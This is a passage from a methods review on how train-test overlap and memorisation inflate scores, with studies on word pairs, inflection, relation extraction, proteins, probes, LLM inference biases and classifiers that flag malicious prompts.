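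Word pairs need four classes, because the slots differ. Park and Marcotte recommend the same for pairs of a drug and a protein. If *dog* and *animal* occur in training but *otter*, *pet*, *van* and *vehicle* do not, the classes are:

| Words seen in training | Example |
|---|---|
| Both | *dog–animal*, as a new pair |
| First only | *dog–pet* |
| Second only | *otter–animal* |
| Neither | *van–vehicle* |

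A random split can mix these classes without anyone noticing. Suppose a word occurs in two pairs and 70% of all pairs go into training. If one of the word's pairs is in the test set, there is a 30% chance that the other is too, which leaves the word with no training example. The narrower words in the 2012 dataset occur about twice on average, so its random-split scores already include many partly new pairs. In BLESS, almost none of the 200 nouns would be new in a random test set.

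The scheme also uses pairs that a lexical split discards. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* divides proteins into two groups, A and B. It trains on four fifths of the pairs within A and tests on the rest (C1), on pairs that join A to B (C2), and on pairs within B (C3). With 10,000 word pairs and 70% of the words in A, this would give about 3,920 training pairs and test sets of 980, 4,200 and 900 pairs, and a lexical split would discard the 4,200 in C2.

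All the scores come from one classifier, so differences in training data cannot explain the gaps between them. The test sets can still differ in difficulty, so each one needs its own baselines. Researchers could sort the pairs with two new words by how similar each word is to its nearest neighbour in the training set, which would show how much of the C3 score depends on words like *lorry*.

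## The same problem in text and protein classifiers

The overlap that inflates scores on word pairs can occur in any dataset whose examples share parts. In tests of word inflection, the shared part is usually a dictionary form. In relation extraction it can be a whole fact, in document classification a telltale phrase, and in protein research a protein or a close relative of one. Researchers in each field have tried to keep shared items from appearing in both the training and test sets, and scores fell by amounts ranging from under 2 points to the entire margin over chance.

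### Dictionary forms in inflection

In morphological inflection, a system has to produce the form of a word that matches a given dictionary form, or lemma, and a set of grammatical features. Given *walk* and "past", it should produce *walked*. A random split puts each combination of lemma and features in only one set, but a test lemma can still occur in training with other features, which helps the system. For example, a system can't tell from the German noun *Kind* (child) that its plural is *Kinder* and not *Kinds*. If it has seen *Kinder* in training, it can produce the dative plural *Kindern* by adding the regular ending *-n*.

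Payne and Kodner (2025), in *Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That*, measured this advantage in 36 languages. For each language, they trained every system on 7,000 forms and tested it on 2,000, half of them from lemmas that occurred in training and half from new ones. They repeated this with five random splits. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| System | Seen lemmas | Unseen lemmas | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
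| Character transformer | 92.6 | 75.8 | 16.8 |
| CLUZH | 92.1 | 83.2 | 8.9 |
| DeepSpin | 91.9 | 83.8 | 8.1 |
| Average | 92.2 | 80.9 | 11.3 |

Each pair of scores comes from the same training data, so lost data cannot explain the fall.

In 2022, Goldman, Guriel and Tsarfaty had reported a much larger fall of 30 points, from 88% to 58%, in the average accuracy of four systems. They took data in 90 languages from a 2020 competition and split them again so that all forms of a lemma went into the same set. Payne and Kodner found a flaw in this comparison. A random split puts at least one form of nearly every lemma into the training set, but the new split put only about 70% of the lemmas there. It reduced the number of training forms by just 3.5% on average, but the number of different lemmas by 29%.

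Payne and Kodner conclude that this loss inflated the 30-point figure, but they estimate that it explains only a small part of that figure. When they repeated the 2022 comparison on three language families, the average fall was 16.5 points. Their statistical model predicts a fall of 15.7 points with the lost lemmas and 13.1 without them, a difference of about 2.5.

The choice of systems and languages probably mattered more. One of the four systems in 2022 was a simple recurrent network that fell from 85% to 39%, and Payne and Kodner left it out. Half of the languages in the 2022 data had no more than 141 training lemmas, whereas the median in the 36-language study was 1,015. Accuracy on unseen lemmas rises with the number of training lemmas, so languages with very little data increase the average drop.

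Training and test sets can also share grammatical features. In *Morphological Inflection*, Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023) sorted test items by whether the lemma, the feature set, both or neither had occurred in training, much as Park and Marcotte did with protein pairs. Across six languages, accuracy differed by less than 2 points between seen and unseen lemmas, but by about 50 points between seen and unseen feature sets. Random splits had hidden this gap because, with the larger training sets, 96% of the test items had feature sets that occurred in training.

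Those 50 points do not measure memorisation, though, because holding out a feature can remove information that the system needs. A system that has never seen an English past tense cannot know that it usually ends in *-ed*. English had the largest gap, at 80 points with the larger training sets. Turkish and Swahili are a fairer test, because each feature corresponds roughly to its own affix and a system could build a new combination from affixes it has already seen. The gaps were still 52 points for Turkish and 39 for Swahili.

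The competitions changed their splits in response. The 2022 organisers reported results for all four kinds of overlap, and the 2023 organisers separated the training and test lemmas in every language. In *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2023 Shared Task 0*, Goldman, Batsuren and colleagues (2023) report that the best system averaged 84.3%, with scores from 55.6% on Navajo to 99.4% on Khaling.

Their Japanese results show that a lemma split can also make the test harder in an unintended way. Words written in Kanji rarely share characters, so many characters in the test set had never occurred in training. The organisers' neural baseline scored 26.3%. The competing neural systems replaced unseen characters with placeholders, copied the originals back afterwards, and scored between 92.8% and 95.3%. The baseline's low score is therefore weak evidence of whether it had learned Japanese inflection.

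*MORFES* (2026), a benchmark for Modern Greek, limits memorisation by choosing rare words instead of splitting the data. Only 8 of its 500 lemmas are very frequent, mostly irregular verbs such as the Greek for *be* and *have*. This is useful for testing models whose training text nobody can filter afterwards. Rare words make recall of a stored form less likely, but they don't rule it out the way invented words would.

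### Facts in relation extraction

A relation extraction system reads a sentence and returns the facts in it as triples, such as (John Wilkes Booth, Kill, President Lincoln). The same name, or even the same triple, can appear in both the training and test sets even if no sentence does. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) found training data leaking into the test sets of several public datasets for relation extraction and for recognising names.

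The overlap is most extreme in two standard datasets, NYT and WebNLG. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does it Really Generalize Well on Unseen Data?*, counted a test triple as seen if the identical triple occurred in training, and as partly seen if a training triple had the same relation and one of the same entities in the same position. About 90% of the test triples in both datasets were seen, and less than 2% were unseen. The unseen share never exceeded 2% in a million random reshuffles of the data.

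They therefore built a new split by repeatedly choosing a rare triple and moving every sentence that contained it into the test set. These are the results on NYT for TPLinker, the best of three systems, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test triples | Share, original | F1, original | Share, new split | F1, new split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 89.6% | 96.0 | 14.2% | 83.3 |
| Partly seen | 8.6% | 65.9 | 66.7% | 66.7 |
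| Unseen | 1.8% | 50.3 | 19.1% | 46.8 |
| All | 100% | 92.4 | 100% | 64.7 |

The overall score fell by 28 points, but the scores on partly seen and unseen triples hardly moved. Most of the fall comes from the new mix of test triples. Applying the original scores to the new shares gives:

0.142 × 96.0 + 0.667 × 65.9 + 0.191 × 50.3 ≈ 67.2

F1 scores do not average exactly, but the same calculation with the original shares gives 92.6, close to the actual 92.4. The change of mix alone accounts for about 25 of the 28 points. TPLinker was about as weak on new facts in the original test set, which contained too few of them to affect the total.

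Lee and colleagues also tried to make the systems rely less on names. In some training sentences, they replaced the entities with random strings, so that only the rest of the sentence could reveal the relation. This helped a great deal on a test set whose entities they had replaced with other words, where TPLinker's F1 on NYT rose from 30.0 to 42.9. On the new split, which has real names, its F1 barely changed, going from 64.7 to 64.5. The system seems to have learned to handle odd names more than to extract new facts.

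A low score on new triples does not prove that a system gets the seen ones from memory, since they may simply be easier. Taillé, Guigue and colleagues (2021), in *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction*, examined this in two ways. They first compared three systems with a lookup table that could only repeat labels from training. On CoNLL04, a dataset in which most entities are proper names, the F1 scores were:

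| System | Seen triples | Partly seen | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 90.9 | – | – | 35.5 |
| SpERT | 91.4 | 67.0 | 59.0 | 69.3 |
| PURE | 90.1 | 66.6 | 58.6 | 68.3 |
| TABTO | 92.6 | 72.6 | 64.8 | 74.0 |

On seen triples, the lookup table did about as well as the neural systems. On another dataset, ACE05, it scored only 37.9 on seen triples, while the three systems scored about 85. Many entities in ACE05 are words such as *it* and *which*, whose labels vary from sentence to sentence. As with word pairs, memorising an item helps only if it repeats with a consistent label.

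Taillé and colleagues then swapped the two entities in test sentences. "John Wilkes Booth, who assassinated President Lincoln, was an actor" became a sentence in which Lincoln assassinated Booth. A system that reads the sentence should now return the reversed triple, and one that relies on memory should return the original. For killings, the F1 scores were:

| System | Original sentences | Swapped, correct triple | Swapped, old triple |
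|---|---|---|---|
| SpERT | 86.2 | 35.0 | 57.8 |
| TABTO | 89.6 | 27.6 | 59.5 |
| PURE | 84.1 | 52.3 | 14.3 |

SpERT and TABTO returned the old triple more often than the one in the sentence. They may not have learned it from the labelled data, because all three systems use BERT, a language model that was already trained on a great deal of text and could have learned from it who killed Lincoln. But PURE uses BERT too and made this mistake far less often. Taillé and colleagues attribute the difference to PURE's design, which uses one model to find the entities and another to classify the relation. The second model can use the entities' types, such as "person", and so depends less on particular names. PURE had the lowest score on the original sentences and the highest on the swapped ones, so ranking the systems by their ordinary test scores gave the wrong order for how well they extract what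 a sentence states.

### Key phrases in documents

A document classifier can take a similar shortcut by spotting a few phrases that usually go with one class. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, built a split to prevent this:

1. Train a simple word-counting classifier on all the documents and pick out the phrases most strongly tied to each class.
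2. For each class, link every key phrase to the documents that contain it.
3. Put the largest connected group of documents in the training set and all the others in the test set.

No key phrase can then occur in both the training and test sets, although most ordinary words still do. For example, among papers on artificial intelligence, the phrase *reinforcement learning* ended up in the training set and *bayesian networks* in the test set.

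The experiments used three collections: abstracts of scientific papers in 127 subject areas, film reviews in five classes from most negative to most positive, and a smaller set of reviews labelled positive or negative. The accuracies below are for a random split and the key-phrase split. BiLSTM is a neural network that reads the text in both directions.

| Model | Abstracts, random | Abstracts, key phrases | Five-class reviews, random | Five-class reviews, key phrases | Two-class reviews, random | Two-class reviews, key phrases |
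|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.2 | 40.6 | 60.0 | 41.9 | 90.5 | 80.6 |
| BiLSTM | 67.8 | 46.5 | 64.8 | 48.9 | 91.4 | 83.1 |
| BiLSTM, random embeddings | 67.5 | 48.7 | 62.8 | 51.4 | 89.7 | 84.1 |
| BiLSTM, word dropout | 67.2 | 49.1 | 64.0 | 52.6 | 91.2 | 86.0 |

Logistic regression, which weighs phrases separately, loses more than the BiLSTM on all three collections. The last two rows show two attempts to stop the network from memorising. In the first, Sachan and colleagues replaced one word in some of the key phrases with a placeholder and gave the placeholder a new random embedding each time it occurred. These embeddings can't identify a word, unlike the fixed random vectors that Weeds and colleagues gave to words. The second method leaves out words at random during training, dropping a word more often if it strongly influences what the network learns.

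Both methods raise scores on new key phrases and slightly lower them on familiar ones. But on the abstracts, even the better method recovers only 2.6 of the 21.3 points that the BiLSTM lost.

Some of the remaining loss probably comes from lost coverage, since a classifier trained on papers about other parts of artificial intelligence had little chance to learn that *bayesian networks* belongs there too. The split may also put harder documents in the test set. A document with few key phrases gives a classifier fewer clues, and it tends to land in the test set because it is less likely to belong to the largest connected group. Abstract lengths are consistent with this, averaging 162 words in training and 140 in the test set, compared with 153 in both under the random split.

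### Proteins and their relatives

Biologists want to use the amino-acid sequences of two proteins to predict whether the proteins interact, because testing every pair in the laboratory is not feasible. Deep learning papers have typically reported accuracies of 95% to 99%. Reim, Hartebrodt and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction* that such models plateau at 65% accuracy on unbiased data.

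Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024), in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, investigated where the high scores came from by retraining six deep learning methods on seven datasets of yeast and human proteins. A method could in principle score well by finding features of the two sequences that allow the proteins to bind. It could also learn which proteins usually have the label "interacts", or copy the labels of similar proteins from training.

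In two of the human datasets, most proteins had almost only positive or almost only negative labels. A few "hub" proteins have very many known partners, while the negative pairs had been drawn evenly from all proteins. In the dataset called HUANG, 87% of the positive test pairs and 86% of the negative ones contained a protein whose training labels pointed to the right answer. A classifier that got all of these right and guessed the rest would have an accuracy of:

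0.865 + 0.135 / 2 ≈ 0.93

Most of the retrained methods came close to that figure. On a stricter dataset designed to avoid hubs, the shares were 40% and 51%, so the same calculation gives 73%. The median published accuracy was 98% on HUANG and 77% on the stricter set.

Bernett and colleagues checked whether the methods used these labels by shuffling the partners in the positive training pairs while keeping each protein's expected number of partners. This is like training a word-pair classifier on mismatched pairs such as sofa–animal labelled yes. The shuffled pairs no longer contained any biological information, yet accuracy on the real test pairs fell only slightly.

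They then removed similar sequences as well. They divided each species' proteins into two blocks with as little similarity as possible between them, trained on pairs from one block and tested on pairs from the other. Every method's performance fell to chance, including that of PIPR, which had reached 97% on a popular yeast dataset, according to *Towards a more accurate and reliable evaluation*. With random splits, simple classifiers given only sequence similarities had done about as well as most of the deep networks on the larger datasets.

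Dividing the data into blocks also leaves fewer training pairs, so chance-level scores do not prove that sequences lack usable information about new proteins. Bernett and colleagues therefore published a larger dataset for future tests, with three dissimilar groups of proteins. *Democratizing protein language models with parameter-efficient fine-tuning* gives its size as 163,192 training pairs, 59,246 validation pairs and 52,035 test pairs, half of them positive. The positive and negative pairs are balanced so that a protein's number of partners does not reveal the label.

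Recent models do only modestly better than chance on these data. *PLM-interact*, which adapts a language model trained on protein sequences, ranks a true pair above a false one 70% of the time, as does a rival model, TUnA. Guessing would give 50%. In tests on other species, both models did better when the test proteins were more similar to those in training.

### What counts as a repeat

All these filters require researchers to decide in advance which item a classifier might memorise, and they protect only against that item. Separating lemmas leaves the feature sets shared, and separating sentences leaves the facts shared. Even with the right item, a filter that looks for exact matches can miss near-copies, as these examples show:

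| Task | Item kept out of training | Near-copy that an exact filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | *Kind*, plural *Kinder* | *Schulkind* (schoolchild), plural *Schulkinder* |
| Relation extraction | Booth killed President Lincoln | Booth killed Abraham Lincoln |
| Document classification | *recommender systems* | *recommendation engines* |
| Protein interaction | one protein | a protein with almost the same sequence |

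The problem is most serious for proteins, because evolution has produced whole families of them with similar sequences and often similar partners.

Unlike single words, whole texts almost never repeat exactly, so an exact filter would find almost nothing to remove. In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) used embeddings to find the most similar training text for each test text, and copied its label. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, the copied label was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a fully trained model and 26% for guessing. For a test article about the insurer Allianz and a court ruling on the World Trade Center, the nearest training article reported the same ruling. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles written to be difficult for machines, the copied label was right only 51.8% of the time, hardly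 better than guessing.

A test may still be useful even if copying scores highly on it. The nearest article may report the same event, but it may also be a different story about business, and recognising business news is what the classifier is for. How much similarity to allow depends on what the score is for, as with *van* and *lorry*. Biologists especially need predictions for proteins unlike any they have studied.

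Bernett and colleagues' dataset still has some similarity between its sets, although they removed sequences above a 40% similarity threshold. *Addendum*, a 2026 supplement to the paper on the data-splitting program DataSAIL, reports remaining leakage of 0.364 on a scaled measure, compared with 0.047 for a split made by DataSAIL. A lower figure is expected because DataSAIL is designed to minimise leakage, but the difference is nearly eightfold. If recent models still rely partly on related proteins for their success, their scores should fall again on the DataSAIL split.

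## Classifiers built on pretrained language models

Counter-memorisation filtering only controls which labelled pairs a classifier learns from. Many classifiers now take their inputs from a language model that has already learned to predict words in a huge collection of text, and the filter doesn't change that text. For the test pair *Mumbai–city*, the collection probably contains sentences such as "Mumbai is a city in India". If someone has posted the dataset online, the collection may even contain the test pairs with their answers.

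Ordinary word embeddings are also trained on unfiltered text, but a classifier needs labelled pairs to learn how to use them. A large language model can often answer a question about Mumbai without any labelled pairs. A test for memorised labels can miss answers that come from pretraining, and vice versa, so researchers have to check for each separately.

### Probes and random labels

The problem of memorised labels recurs almost unchanged in probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to find out whether a language model's internal representations encode a property such as part of speech. A probe that correctly labels *cat* as a noun may have found something that nouns have in common, or it may have memorised the label for *cat*.

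Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can memorise. Their control tasks randomise the labels, whereas Weeds and colleagues randomised the vectors. For each word in the vocabulary, Hewitt and Liang drew one of 45 parts of speech at random, with common ones more likely. If they drew "verb" for *cat*, *cat* counted as a verb in every sentence. Because the labels are random, a probe has to memorise the label of each word and can only guess the labels of words absent from training. If 95% of the words in the test text also occurred in training and guesses are right 10% of the time, the best possible score is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 95.5%.

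The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results, in percent, for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
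| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network is far better at memorising random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes, because the network could have memorised the real labels too, although this result doesn't show that it did. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 12.2 points on the random labels and by 0.1 points on the real task, so the real task needed very little of the extra capacity.

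Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe even if that layer doesn't represent parts of speech any better.

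Selectivity is harder to compare between tasks. In one task, the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task had only three possible rules: a word always pointed to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A network with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control task and 92.3% on the real task, for a selectivity of −0.7. This result is a reason for caution about the probe, but it probably also reflects how easy the three rules are to learn.

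Later work questioned whether a control score measures the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model reached 74.48% on random parts of speech. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. One likely reason for the high score is that such a probe draws on the language model's capacity to learn the random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the length of the shortest message that conveys all the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that has to store a separate label for every word needs a long message, even if its accuracy is high.

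Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, presents selectivity as a check on probes. Researchers can adapt the random labels to whatever shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying an internal state from a chain of reasoning into another run will help a model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

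### Seen and unseen words with their real labels

Rosa and colleagues (2020) argue in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* that random labels have another drawback, which is that they change the data. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns where they exist, so a probe that memorises random labels may memorise much less when the labels are real. Rosa and colleagues therefore kept the original labels and compared the probe's accuracy on seen and unseen words.

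An ordinary lexical split is impractical here, because a language model needs whole sentences and any two large sets of sentences share most of their common words. Words that happen to be missing from the training sentences are mostly rare, so a simple comparison would confuse memorisation with rarity. Rosa and colleagues avoided this with a symmetrical procedure:

1. Divide the training sentences at random into halves A and B.
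2. Train the probe on A only.
3. Count a word as seen if it occurs in A but not in B, and as unseen if it occurs in B but not in A. Ignore words that occur in both.
4. Compare the probe's accuracy on the two groups of words in the same test sentences.

Only chance decides which group a word joins, so the two groups should be equally difficult. Rosa and colleagues applied the method to a system that translates Czech into English. They probed both its static embeddings, which are the same wherever a word occurs, and its contextual representations, which depend on the sentence. The accuracies for parts of speech, in percent, are averages over ten random divisions:

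| Input and probe | Training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, linear | 50 | 98.5 | 74.3 | 24.1 |
| Static, linear | 30,000 | 93.5 | 88.0 | 5.4 |
| Static, hidden layer | 50 | 98.5 | 76.6 | 21.8 |
| Static, hidden layer | 30,000 | 98.4 | 94.2 | 4.1 |
| Contextual, linear | 50 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 3.3 |
| Contextual, linear | 30,000 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 0.0 |
| Contextual, hidden layer | 50 | 97.7 | 93.3 | 4.4 |
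| Contextual, hidden layer | 30,000 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 1.6 |

Contextual representations greatly reduce the gap between scores with and without shared words, presumably because a word no longer has one fixed vector that a probe can memorise. More training data also reduces the gap.

Rosa and colleagues write that the stronger classifier, the one with a hidden layer, memorises more. Their figures support this for contextual representations, but with static embeddings the hidden layer narrows the gap between accuracy on seen and unseen words at every training size. With 500 sentences, the two probes on static embeddings scored 97.6% and 97.8% on seen words, but on unseen words the probe with a hidden layer scored 87.4% and the other 80.5%. A smaller gap can therefore mean that a probe generalises better, even if it memorises just as much.

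The comparison almost never includes the words that a probe has most opportunity to memorise, because common words rarely fall entirely into half B. For a word that occurs in k training sentences, the probability is about (1/2)ᵏ, which is one in four for two sentences but about one in a thousand for ten.

### Familiar conclusions

Control tasks and unseen words test what a probe learned from its labels, but they can't detect answers that the language model learned during pretraining. Those answers matter most when researchers prompt the model directly.

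In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) asked three models of the time whether one statement follows from another. The only labelled data the models received was four worked examples in the prompt, so there was almost nothing for a filter to remove. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas". McKenna and colleagues replaced the first statement with an unrelated one containing the same names, such as "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion was still true but no longer followed.

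Each model was also asked separately whether the conclusion was true. If a model had said yes, it was about twice as likely to answer wrongly that the conclusion followed from the unrelated statement (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). In a manual check, 9.6% of the altered pairs were valid inferences, so a few of the answers counted as errors were correct.

McKenna and colleagues then changed the names. If India exports tons of rice, then India exports rice, and the inference remains valid when Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of the valid inferences with the original names, 55.3% with other well-known names chosen at random, and 66.5% with rare names. Familiar names seem to trigger what a model has learned about them, even when the inference doesn't depend on it.

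To measure the effect on scores, they separated pairs in which familiarity points to the right answer from pairs in which it points to the wrong one. They also tested with placeholders such as "location X" instead of names. On this scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Model | Familiarity helps | Familiarity misleads | Helps, placeholders | Misleads, placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
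| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

The pairs in which familiarity misleads could be harder for other reasons, but removing the names narrows the gap for all three models, so the names account for a good part of it. The result resembles that of a classifier that judges from the conclusion alone. However, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that such a classifier learns its shortcut from flaws in the labelled data, while familiarity bias comes from pretraining.

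Models can also rely on how common words are. A general verb such as *talk* usually occurs more often than a specific one such as *whisper*, and "X whispers to Y" implies "X talks to Y" but not the reverse. A model can therefore do fairly well by saying yes whenever the conclusion has the more common verb. McKenna and colleagues had found signs of this in 2023. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested it on newer models, before and after fine-tuning them on labelled inferences. These are areas under the curve, on which higher is better:

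| Model | Frequency helps, before | Frequency misleads, before | Frequency helps, after | Frequency misleads, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

For the three smaller models, nearly all the improvement came on pairs where frequency gives the right answer, because frequency also predicted the right answer in the fine-tuning data. In the valid inferences there, the conclusion's verb was on average almost six times as frequent as the premise's verb, and in the invalid ones it was less frequent. Fine-tuning therefore rewarded the models for relying on frequency, which they already did.

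Removing shared words from the fine-tuning data would not stop a classifier from using word frequency, because verbs it has not seen there also differ in frequency. Frequency is like prototypicality in this respect. It is also a real clue to hypernymy, because the broader verb in WordNet's verb pairs is about three times as common as the narrower one. All four models are small or old by current standards, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

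### Malicious prompts and word counts

Some researchers propose using probes to detect malicious requests to a language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one collection of ordinary instructions or questions. On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. Wang and colleagues then trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, for the same task. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

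Because the two classes came from different collections, any difference in the collections' vocabulary or phrasing also predicts the label. Naive Bayes shows how well such differences can separate the classes, much as Levy and colleagues' lookup table did for word pairs, but not whether the probes use them. Two other tests give more direct evidence. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless but kept the form of the sentence, the probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless.

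The probes' accuracy fell by 4 to 99 points on collections they had not trained on. They still recognised 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts, but never more than 44% of the malicious ones. A classifier that called every prompt harmless would show a more extreme version of this pattern. Accuracy alone can't show whether the probes were unable to tell the two kinds apart or whether their threshold was badly placed for new data, as it was for Sanchez Carmona and Riedel's classifiers on medical word pairs.

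When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. They conclude that the models can recognise harmful requests but the probes fail to use this ability. This is plausible, but the prompt collections they used had been public since 2023 or 2024, so some of the prompts may have been in the models' pretraining data, along with descriptions of them as malicious.

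Readers can judge such scores better if researchers report how much the training and test prompts overlap. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, do this for a small classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. They measure the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of words two prompts share divided by the number of different words in both together. If T is the set of words in a test prompt and Rⱼ the set in training prompt j, the test prompt's score is its similarity to the closest training prompt:

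similarity(T) = maxⱼ |T ∩ Rⱼ| / |T ∪ Rⱼ|

The word sets {bake, rye, bread} and {bake, sourdough, bread} share two of their four distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5. Islam and Surdeanu left out very common words such as *the* and repeated the calculation with pairs of adjacent words.

They published the full distribution for every combination of training set and test set from different sources. The share of test prompts that scored below 0.3 ranged from 58% to 99%. However, the distribution also shows something an average would have hidden: 10.2% of the test prompts in AEGIS2.0 were near-copies of training prompts in WildGuardMix, with a similarity of at least 0.9.

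A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 82% on such a test set and gets every near-copy right. Its accuracy on the other prompts is then:

(0.82 − 0.102) / 0.898 ≈ 0.80

The near-copies would have added about 2 points. Scores for each band of similarity would replace this guess with a measurement.

Low similarity between whole prompts does not rule out memorised words, because one telltale word can recur in prompts that are otherwise different. Islam and Surdeanu's training method includes a score that could reveal this. For each word, they count its occurrences in safe and unsafe contexts:

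polarisation = |safe − unsafe| / (safe + unsafe)

A word with 90 unsafe occurrences and 10 safe ones scores 0.8. These scores make some training errors count more heavily. Listing them would also help readers see how well a lookup table might do on the data.

### Identifiers that resemble words

Pretraining exposure matters most when the pretraining text could contain the answers. Wu and Kapelner (2026), in *Predicting Contextual Informativeness for Vocabulary Learning using Deep Learning*, fine-tuned a Qwen3 model to predict how helpful people would find a passage for learning a particular word. The pretraining text probably included most of the 937 words but probably not people's ratings of the passages, so holding out a tenth of the words in each round is still a meaningful test. They report better accuracy on words from the training set but give no figures for the difference.

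Biomedical identifiers are a harder case, because published papers often print a term next to its identifier. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to match terms to their identifiers in three vocabularies. The Gene Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology use arbitrary codes, such as GO:0005634 for *nucleus* and HP:0001337 for *tremor*. Gene symbols resemble the names of their proteins, such as TP53 for *tumor protein p53*.

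For each vocabulary, Pericharla and colleagues trained on 200 pairs, each phrased in five ways, and tested on the remaining pairs. They recorded which answers fine-tuning corrected and which it spoiled. The figures are percentages of the pairs in each group, and the column for answers before fine-tuning is calculated from the published results:

| Task | Trained pairs: newly right | Unseen pairs: right before | Unseen pairs: newly right | Unseen pairs: newly wrong |
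|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype term to code | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Gene Ontology term to code | 77.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gene symbol to protein | 48.0 | 22.7 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Protein to gene symbol | 24.0 | 73.8 | 7.0 | 4.6 |

For the Gene Ontology, the model memorised most of the training pairs and got slightly worse on the others. A low score on unseen codes is expected, since the model can't work out 0005634 from the word *nucleus* or from 200 other pairs. The model improved on unseen pairs only for gene symbols, where fine-tuning corrected 13.9% of the answers but spoiled 6.0%, a net gain of about 8 points.

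"Unseen" here means only that a pair was missing from the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the right symbol for almost three quarters of the unseen proteins. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly made existing knowledge easier to retrieve. Someone who saw only the final score of about 76% on these proteins could easily credit fine-tuning with an ability that came almost entirely from pretraining.

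Pericharla and colleagues attribute the gains on unseen pairs to the resemblance between symbols and names. In the model's embeddings, a protein name had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to its own symbol and 0.48 to the other symbols, while terms in the other two vocabularies were no closer to their own codes than to the rest. But gene symbols also occur in biomedical papers, on average, at least a hundred times as often as phenotype codes, so the model had many more chances to learn the pairs in pretraining. Comparing gene symbols with codes of similar frequency would help separate the two explanations. So would testing the model on symbols introduced after its pretraining ended, because it could only work those out from the protein's name.
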